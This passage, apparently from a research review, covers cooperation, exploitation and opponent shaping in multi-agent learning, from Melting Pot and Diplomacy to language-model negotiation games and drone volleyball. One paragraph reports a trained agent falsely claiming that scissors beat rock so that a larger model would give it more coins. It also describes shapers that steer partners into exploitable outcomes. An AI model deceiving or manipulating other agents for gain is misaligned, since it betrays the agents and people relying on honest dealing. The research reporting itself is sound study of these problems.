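Prosocial training had a drawback in other games. In Bach or Stravinsky, which resembles the volleyball example, two players prefer different choices but have to agree to receive payoffs of 3 and 2. Two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well as their selfish versions with familiar partners, but their scores fell closer to random with unfamiliar ones. According to Leibo and colleagues, the agents had learned only to cooperate, so players that did not cooperate could exploit them.

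A formula that Long, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Role Play*, use for training helps to explain this. It replaces an agent's reward $r_i$ with a mixture of its own reward and the average reward of the others, $\bar{r}_{-i}$:

$$r_i' = \cos(\theta)\, r_i + \sin(\theta)\, \bar{r}_{-i}$$

At an angle θ of 0° the agent is selfish, and at 45° it gives its own reward and its teammate's equal weight. In the volleyball game, a player at 45° receives about 2.83 whether it attacks or sets, because the two payoffs add up to 4 in either role, so training gives it no incentive to avoid setting every time. Long and colleagues train one policy to play at many different angles and to estimate the angles of its co-players. They report that this policy does better with unfamiliar agents in Clean Up than the methods they compared it with.

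Several Melting Pot tests examine how a group divides the cleaning. In one, three free riders that never clean join four of the agents under test. A group that relies on particular members to clean is unlikely to do well if those members are missing. In another, four scripted players alternate between cleaning for 250 time steps and picking apples for 250. The agents under test should clean while the scripted players pick apples, but an agent that permanently decides who the cleaners are will not adjust when the scripted players switch tasks.

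The main score can count exploiting teammates as success. In one test, four scripted players do nearly all the cleaning and rarely eat, and the three agents under test score highest by picking apples and leaving the cleaning to them. The main score counts only the rewards of the agents under test, so Leibo and colleagues propose supplementing it with the co-players' rewards and a measure of how equally those rewards are distributed.

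Like switching roles, sharing rewards can make the division of labour fairer. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) let agents learn to give part of their reward to others, so that those who harvest can share with those who clean. They report that this produced a stable division of labour. In the volleyball game, an attacker that gave its teammate 1 of its 3 points would leave both players with 2, and neither would have to switch roles.

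### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Separate interests also make conventions more important. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe and have to form temporary alliances to make progress. One player can order a unit to support another's attack, but the support works only if it matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk to each other, so they have to coordinate through their moves.

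Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored an average of 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. They then used the method to train an agent for the seven-player game and tested it against six copies of another program. A player as good as the other six would score about 14.3%.

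| Single player | Six copies of | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot had learned from human games. One DORA playing against six SearchBots did slightly worse than average, but one SearchBot playing against six DORAs did far worse. Even a DORA from one training run did poorly against six from another. DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of an older program, DipNet, so it was not simply a weak player.

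Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the training runs probably reached different equilibria, each with its own habits. Such habits matter less in the two-player game because the players are strictly opponents and never need each other's support. With seven players, a newcomer may fail because it doesn't coordinate its support orders with the others' moves, or because the six familiar players cooperate against it. The scores alone don't show which happened, but records of whose orders matched and who attacked whom could.

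### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can exploit a partner that is free to refuse. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3.

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can fix the proportion between its own gains and its partner's, whatever the partner does. One such strategy always defects after the partner has defected, and cooperates with probability 0.6 after the partner has cooperated. If the partner cooperates in a share y of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 0.6y of them in the long run. Their gains above the 1 point they would earn from mutual defection are:

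$$\text{Partner: } -y + 3(0.6y) = 0.8y \qquad \text{Extortioner: } 3y - 0.6y = 2.4y$$

The extortioner always gains three times as much as its partner. The partner still does best by cooperating in every round, which earns it 1.8 points instead of 1.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, follows the same kind of rule but returns all of the partner's cooperation. The table shows what happens when the partner chooses its best reply to different versions:

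| Cooperation returned | Partner's best reply | Partner's average | Player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (tit-for-tat) | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | Always cooperate | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 40% | Always cooperate | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 20% | Always defect | 1 | 1 |

A player can guarantee itself 1 point by always defecting. Extortion therefore passes the security test and fails the fairness test, just as the fixed split did. If an extortioner returns 60%, the partner could punish it by defecting, which would lower the extortioner's score by 2.4 points per round and the partner's by only 0.8. But an agent that only learns what earns it the most will accept the unfair terms.

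### Shaping a partner that learns

Opponent shaping is a family of training methods in which an agent takes into account that its actions change what its partner learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, describe LOLA (2018), short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, as the best-known example. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two policies, V¹ and V² the players' expected rewards, and η the size of the partner's learning step. An ordinary learner tries to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). LOLA increases the reward it expects after the partner's next update:

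$$V^1\big(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 + \eta \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)\big)$$

Two LOLA agents that trained together learned tit-for-tat. However, LOLA requires knowledge of how the partner learns and accounts for only the partner's next update. M-FOS, a 2022 successor, removes both limits. An M-FOS agent trains over many games while its partner keeps learning between them, and it learns by trial and error how its own play affects the partner's later behaviour.

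Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this idea to a small language model. The shaper played five episodes of 20 rounds against another copy of the model. The copy updated its policy after every episode, while the shaper updated only after all five, to raise its total reward. When two ordinary learners played the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting. The shaper instead led its partner into outcomes that the shaper could exploit, both in this game and in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way.

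In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters earn the most if they hunt together, the same method improved coordination and raised their combined reward. Shaping can therefore produce cooperation or exploitation, depending on the game and on whether the partner merely adapts or tries to shape the agent in return.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied what happens when both players can shape each other. They used small sequence models, which can adjust to a partner during a game by taking its earlier moves into account, without any change to their parameters. The experiment had three steps:

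1. A model trained against many simple strategies and learned to find a good reply to each within a game.
2. The researchers froze this model and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. Two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, and both became more cooperative.

The example of the 60% extortioner may explain why the last step is possible. If two such players never change their rule, cooperation dies out, because each returns less than it receives. But each would gain by cooperating more often, since it gives up 1 point each time it cooperates and gets back 1.8, so learning can push both towards cooperation.

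Weis and colleagues also obtained cooperation in a single training process by having agents play half their games against another learner and half against randomly chosen simple strategies. Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting. So did agents that knew from the start whom they were playing, since they did not need to learn to adapt. The experiments used only one two-player game, so it isn't clear how well the result extends to larger teams.

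### Language models that train against themselves

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used ordinary self-play to train language models from several families in three games, giving each agent its own reward. All the models became greedy, even though one might expect their earlier training on human writing to make them cooperate more readily than agents that start from nothing.

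In Trust-and-Split, the most complex of the games, two agents divide ten coins in every round. Their private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which agent values each coin at 10 points and which values it at 1. The agents exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. They earn the most together if the agent with the higher value always gets all the coins, and both benefit over time because the values vary from round to round.

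The researchers compared greedy agents with cooperative ones trained on the sum of both rewards. They also tested Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that is easier to use with large models than LOLA. It adds a term to the learning signal. If $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ measure how much better than expected an action at time t turned out for the agent and its partner, the new signal is:

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

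The sum covers the agent's own recent results, γ gives less weight to older ones, and β sets the strength of the effect. The agent learns to reciprocate because training favours actions that help the partner when the agent has done well recently, and actions that hurt the partner when it has done badly.

| Pairing | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
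| Cooperative, cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative, greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

An agent can guarantee itself an average of 27.5 points by asking for all ten coins every time, because it then gets at least half. The cooperative agent earns well below this with a greedy partner, so it fails the security test as well as the fairness test. The greedy partner earns 50.6, barely more than the 49.9 each that two cooperative agents earn together. The Advantage Alignment agent earns nearly the guaranteed amount against a greedy agent. It takes somewhat more than its share from a cooperative partner, but that partner still earns much more than each of two greedy agents would together.

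Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against frozen ones, as in the exploitability tests. A new agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running at a low reasoning level. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock to get more coins, and the larger model accepted the claim. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned a higher reward.

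The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with a model from another family failed. Advantage Alignment also needs information about the partner's rewards during training, which agents from competing companies would probably not share. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses the harder case of an agent that learns only from its own reward and has to sustain cooperation, resist exploitation and persuade a partner to cooperate when it would otherwise defect.

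### Payoffs, burdens and broken agreements

To detect exploitation within a team, researchers need each agent's payoff as well as the total. They can then compare it with an equal share and with what the agent could guarantee itself. Leibo and colleagues also use an equality measure for the payoffs $r_i$ of m players, with negative payoffs counted as zero:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |r_i - r_j|}{2m \sum_i r_i}$$

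For two players, Q ranges from 0.5, when one gets everything, to 1, when they get the same. The fixed split in the volleyball game scores 0.75 and taking turns scores 1.

Payoffs alone do not show which agent takes the less rewarding role, or when. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with a game in which several agents compete for a single prize. An agent that reaches it alone gets the full reward. If some but not all agents arrive together, each gets a small fixed amount, and if all arrive together, none gets anything. A common fairness measure, the lowest payoff divided by the highest, often exceeded 0.9. But agents can score well on this measure by tying frequently, and it excludes agents that earned nothing.

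The researchers therefore examined every run of n consecutive rounds, where n is the number of agents, and measured how close the agents came to winning once each. With three agents, perfect turn-taking scores 1 on their main measure. Agents that moved at random scored 0.359, and the trained agents scored 0.134. Some of the trained agents could not see who had won the previous round, which makes deliberate turn-taking difficult, but those that could see it also did worse than chance. The measures also depend on order, so two players who win in the repeating order A, B, B, A share the prizes equally but score only 0.5 on the strictest version. Researchers should therefore report each agent's share of the burdensome work as well as when the agent does it.

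The remaining test is to make a partner stop complying. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses a simple way to do this, replacing one strategy with another in the middle of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the volleyball game, suppose a partner that has been taking turns suddenly attacks in every rally. The player can respond in three ways:

| Player's response | Player's average | Partner's average |
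|---|---|---|
| Gives in and always sets | 1 | 3 |
| Keeps taking turns | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always attacks as well | 0 | 0 |

The partner earned 2 by taking turns, so it gains from refusing only if the player gives in. Keeping to the old schedule removes that incentive, and the player loses less this way than by retaliating. But holding out earns the player only 0.5, which is below the guaranteed 0.75, so it shouldn't hold out forever against a partner that never learns.

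Researchers should also bring the original partner back and see whether cooperation resumes. In a recorded game of Trust-and-Split, an Advantage Alignment agent retaliated in round 7 and was cooperating again by round 9, after its partner had resumed cooperating. In Melting Pot's version of Chicken, some scripted players respond to a single aggressive move by refusing to cooperate with anyone they meet for the rest of the game, including players who had nothing to do with that move.

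## What does the role switching in drone volleyball show?

The three drones on each team in Zhang and colleagues' volleyball study share one match result, so none can profit at a teammate's expense. Their role switching could still depend on playing against the opponents they faced in training, or with the teammates they learned it with.

### Seven skills and one strategy network

The drones play on a court 12 metres long and 6 metres wide, with a net at the official height of 2.43 metres. A team may hit the ball up to three times to send it over the net, and no drone may hit it twice in a row. Each match is a single rally of at most 15 seconds, so a win rate in this study is the share of rallies won.

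A drone can carry out seven skills, each with its own neural network:

| Skill | What the drone does | What the strategy can specify |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | Hits the ball into the opponents' court | Target point |
| Receive | Passes a serve to the setter | Nothing |
| Pass | Passes an attack to the setter | Left or right side |
| Set | Places the ball for the attacker | Nothing |
| Attack | Strikes the ball into the opponents' court | Left or right side |
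| Hover | Steadies itself after a hit | Which skill came before |
| GoTo | Flies to a new position | The position |

The skill networks receive information about the ball, their own drone and any instruction from the strategy network, but not about other drones, so they can't react directly to what a teammate does. Only the strategy network receives information about all six drones. Its three outputs select skills for individual drones, with six options for the passer, three for the setter and four for the attacker in Stage II. Because their options differ, the drones can't simply swap jobs.

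Training has three stages:

1. **Stage I** trains the skills one by one, with detailed rewards that the researchers designed by hand. Later skills practise with earlier ones, so the attacker learns to hit balls from a drone that can already set.
2. **Stage II** freezes the skills and trains the strategy through policy-space response oracles, with a population of up to five strategies.
3. **Stage III** refines every skill except serve and receive, one at a time and together with the strategy, against the frozen Stage II team. A refined skill joins the existing ones if it helps to win more than 70% of matches. A new strategy then learns from scratch to use the larger set of skills, again against the frozen Stage II team.

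The Stage I rewards train the passer to send the ball to the front left, where the setter waits, and the setter to send it to the front right for the attacker, so the basic division of labour is not emergent. Nobody programmed the agents' departure from this sequence in Stage III.

### The setter's shot

After Stage II, every team still used three touches, a pass, a set and an attack. After Stage III, Zhang and colleagues observed setters sending the second touch straight over the net, which human players call a dump. The strategy assigned the hover skill to the drone that would normally have attacked.

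The skills had a new reward in Stage III, which helps to explain where the shot came from. At each time step t, a skill π earns:

$$r_t = c_1 w_t + c_2 h_t - c_3 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $w_t$ is 1 when the team wins and −1 when it loses, $h_t$ is 1 when one of the team's rackets hits the ball, and the constants are weights. The last term penalizes moving away from a reference version of the skill, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The formula no longer rewards the setter for placing the ball near the attacker, so the setter is free to win the rally itself.

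The bonus for hits doesn't explain the shot, because two touches earn one fewer bonus than three. But training gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, which favours winning sooner. Without the penalty, the refined skills won hardly any matches, and performance collapsed when it was too strong. The shot probably developed through small changes to the setting skill.

This is only half of a role switch, because the setter takes over the attacker's job of sending the ball across the net without the attacker taking over any of the setter's work. Zhang and colleagues also mention specialised formations, but the rally they analyse shows only the setter's shot.

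They present that rally in six frames. The opponents pass, set and attack. The team under study then passes the ball to its setter, who sends it over for a point. They don't report how often setters use the shot or how often it succeeds, so we can't tell whether it is a regular part of the team's play or a rare event.

Later work by the same group doesn't fill this gap. Besides the volleyball study, Xu and colleagues list one other project based on the VolleyBots simulator, *JuggleRL*, in which a single real drone keeps a ball in the air for up to 462 hits. Zhang and colleagues also tried some individual skills on real drones, such as serving, but the setter's shot has so far appeared only in simulation.

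Behaviour that nobody programmed is not necessarily teamwork. In Stage I, a drone learned to make the ball travel faster by doing a front flip as it attacked, which required no help from a teammate. The setter's shot may also be an individual skill. If so, the attacker's hovering is the only sign of coordination.

### Results against the five baselines

The Stage III team won an average of 82.9% of its matches against five baselines, with 500 matches per pairing and results averaged over three random seeds. It won 71% against the rule-based team from VolleyBots. The other four baselines had learned by self-play without separate skills, and the Stage III team won about 86% of its matches against them, calculated from the overall average.

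The 86% is weak evidence of good teamwork because the same four baselines had shown little teamwork when Xu and colleagues tested them in VolleyBots. Zhang and colleagues used a larger court, so the baselines may have played somewhat differently there.

The two sides also trained very differently. Xu and colleagues trained each method for 1 billion simulated steps in total. Zhang and colleagues used 1 billion steps for a single skill and rewarded each skill for doing its part of a volleyball attack. A team that starts with a working pass, set and attack should beat one that has to discover them, even if its setter never sends the ball over the net.

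The rule-based team is a better test because it can play an organised three-touch attack. Winning 71% of matches against it shows that the Stage III team is competent against a style it did not learn from self-play. But the rule-based team may be especially vulnerable to the setter's shot. Its back drone always takes the first touch, so a ball that drops just behind the net could be hard to reach.

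The 82.9% average doesn't show whether the shot contributed to these wins, and it covers only the Stage III team. Testing the Stage II team against the same five baselines would at least show how much the last stage of training added.

### Results against the Stage II team

Zhang and colleagues do compare the two stages directly, and also test both against a Nash-averaged mixture of other policies. The table gives each team's win rate in per cent:

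| Team | Against Stage II | Against Stage III | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage II | 50.0 | 28.5 ± 8.0 | 31.4 ± 9.3 |
| Stage III | 71.5 ± 8.0 | 50.0 | 47.6 ± 1.0 |

The figures after the ± signs are presumably standard deviations over the three seeds. In 500 matches, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points, so the 8.0 probably reflects differences between training runs. If so, a 95% confidence interval for the 71.5% runs from about 52% to 91%. The Stage III team probably wins more than half its matches against the Stage II team, but three runs are too few to estimate the win rate precisely.

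A bigger problem is that Stage III trained its team to beat this opponent, the frozen Stage II team. It trained both the refined skills and the new strategy against that team, and added a refined skill to the set only if it did well in those matches. Like the 80% that the short shot won against a defence that never came forward, the 71.5% therefore doesn't show what would happen if the opponent adapted.

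Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the Stage II teams in this comparison came from the same training runs as the Stage III teams. If they did, the Stage III teams faced the same opponents they had practised against. If not, the opponents were still closely related, because they had learned from the same skill rewards and always attacked with three touches.

The system trains new policies to beat their predecessors. In Stage II, each new strategy was meant to win 90% of its matches against the existing population. Another strategy trained with the old skills might therefore also have beaten the frozen team. Without testing such a strategy, it isn't clear how much of the 71.5% win rate comes from the refined skills, let alone from the setter's shot.

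### Results against the mixture of policies

The mixture is a broader test. Zhang and colleagues chose ten saved policies from separate training runs: one from each of the four learned baselines, three from Stage II and three from Stage III. They used Nash averaging to decide how often each would be an opponent. The ten did not include the rule-based team.

The Stage III team won 47.6% of its matches against the mixture, compared with 31.4% for the Stage II team. At equilibrium, no policy in the set can win more than half its matches against the mixture, so 47.6% is about as well as a team of the same kind could be expected to do.

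But six of the ten policies came from the system's own stages, and only three received any weight (0.56, 0.37 and 0.07). Zhang and colleagues identify these three by letter without saying which methods produced them. If all three came from Stage III, the test mostly repeats the direct comparison. We would then expect the Stage II team to win about 28.5% and the Stage III team about 50%, which is close to the reported 31.4% and 47.6%. Other mixtures could produce similar figures, so this is only a plausible explanation.

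Even in that case, the Stage III team's advantage would not be limited to one frozen opponent, because the policies in the mixture came from separate runs. But the advantage could still depend on a weakness that all Stage II teams share.

The increase of 16.2 percentage points is also uncertain. If the three runs for each stage were independent, Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, gives a p-value of about 0.09. A real improvement is quite likely, but establishing it would take more runs.

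### Do the drones respond to one another?

None of these results comes from a test that changed a teammate. One network chooses the skills for all three drones, so it is also unclear whether they are separate enough to cooperate.

The team doesn't need a central network during play if all three drones can observe the whole court. Given the same observation, each of the network's outputs makes its random choice independently of the other two, so the team would play the same way if the researchers put a copy of the network on every drone and let each drone use only its own output. This means we can't tell from central control alone whether the setter's choice depends on the attacker, although the copies would still come from one policy that learned as a unit.

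Researchers could use counterfactual policy divergence to investigate why the setter sends the ball over. They would change only the attacker's position in the network's input just after the pass and record what the network chooses for the setter. If the setter becomes more likely to send the ball over when the attacker is badly placed, its choice depends on its teammate. If only the defenders' positions affect the choice, the setter is responding to a gap in the defence. Both may matter, as they often do in human volleyball.

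The attacker's hovering is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. In Stage I, the attack skill begins when the setter hits the ball. If the strategy keeps this timing, it selects attack or hover for the attacker only after the ball has left the setter's racket. By then, the ball's speed and direction show that it is heading over the net. The attacker may hover only because it no longer has a ball to hit.

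The role switching would be more convincing evidence of cooperation if the attacker helped before the setter touched the ball, for example by moving as if to attack and drawing a defender away. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether this happens.

### A useful surprise or an unprepared defence

The best argument that the shot is a sound tactic is that human setters use it too. It can work even against opponents who know about it, because they have to guard against an attack on the second touch as well as the third. This can leave them less prepared for an ordinary attack, so a good team might use the shot only occasionally and still benefit from it in other rallies.

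The shot also makes sense in the team's situation, because if the pass gives the setter a clear chance to score, a third touch is one more opportunity for a mistake. The results against the rule-based team and the mixture are compatible with this explanation, since they show that the Stage III team can compete with opponents other than one frozen team. But they don't show that the shot was responsible for that.

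The best argument that the shot is a trick is that the frozen defence had never practised against a setter who deliberately sent the second touch over the net. In Stage I, the passing drone practised returning balls that an opposing attacker had hit after a set, and its skill began only when the attacker struck the ball. In Stage II, the opponents continued to attack with three touches.

Stage III did not correct this, because the new teams trained only against the frozen Stage II team, which did not use the shot. So none of the system's six policies in the mixture, including the three from Stage III, had practised against the shot. It may succeed mainly because the ball arrives one touch earlier than the defence has learned to expect.

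Both explanations can be true. A sound shot will win more points against opponents who have never seen it. Given how the defenders trained, their lack of preparation probably accounts for at least part of the shot's success. It is unknown how much of that success would remain against a prepared defence.

### Counting and disabling the shot

The simplest missing experiment is to count how often the second touch crosses the net, how often that wins the rally, and against which opponents. The strategy chooses from a short list of skills, so researchers could record every choice along with the ball's path. They should also separate deliberate shots from sets that went wrong, for example by checking whether the strategy had chosen a refined version of the setting skill.

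Because each match is one rally, counting the matches in which setters used the shot would limit how much of the improvement it could explain. Raising the win rate from 50% to 71.5% means turning at least 21.5% of matches from losses into wins. If setters used the shot in only 5% of matches, it could account for at most 5 of the 21.5 percentage points. The rest would have to come from other improvements, such as better passes or harder attacks. It could not come from the threat of the shot, since a frozen opponent does not learn to expect it.

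Researchers could then disable the shot by making the setter use the original setting skill and leaving the rest of the team unchanged. A drop in the win rate would show that the team relies on the refined skill. But the strategy may have learned to position the other drones to suit that skill, so suddenly removing it could exaggerate its importance. A fairer comparison would train a new strategy without the refined skill, using the same amount of computation as in Stage III.

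Researchers could also keep the shot but change what the attacker does, either by making it prepare for an ordinary attack every time or by keeping it in one place throughout the rally. If the shot succeeds just as often, the setter is winning the points by itself. If the shot works better when the attacker moves in a particular way, there is some teamwork to explain.

### Retraining the defence

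To test whether the shot still works against a prepared opponent, researchers would have to freeze the Stage III team and train a new team against it. They could follow the method Xu and colleagues used in VolleyBots, where each exploiter started from an existing fictitious self-play policy and trained for 5,000 steps in 2,048 parallel simulations, without early stopping.

For this test, the defenders must be able to change their passing skill as well as their strategy. A new strategy can send a drone to the right place, but the drone may still fail to return a ball that its old skill wasn't trained to handle. The researchers should also train an exploiter against the Stage II team with the same budget. If the Stage III team loses fewer matches to its exploiter than the Stage II team does, the last stage of training has made the team more robust and not just better at beating one defence.

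Researchers should then retrain the attacking team against the new defence. If the setters still use the shot, even in fewer rallies, researchers should check whether guarding against it makes the defence worse at returning ordinary attacks. If it does, the shot could help the attacking team even when it rarely scores directly.

### Controlling the drones separately

The last experiment would replace the single strategy network with three, one for each drone. Each network would receive only the information available to its own drone and choose only that drone's skill, but all three would still share the team's reward. If setters again learned to send the ball over while their teammates supported them, a central controller could not explain the behavior.

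Separate networks would also allow cross-play, in which researchers team the setter from one training run with the passer and attacker from another, against the same opponents as before. They could first try this with the existing system by having a network from another run choose the setter's skills. The setter should then use the refined skills from that other run, because the two runs may have produced different ones.

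The ordinary three-touch attack has a good chance of still working after this change. The Stage I rewards direct passes to the front left and sets to the front right in every run, so the drones do not need to work out for themselves where these touches should go. But no reward specifies when the setter should use its shot or what the other two drones should do. A team's attacker might have learned to always prepare for a set, or to move back to defend as soon as the pass goes to a certain place. If a new setter then sets the ball for an attacker that has already moved back, the ball will land on the team's own side.
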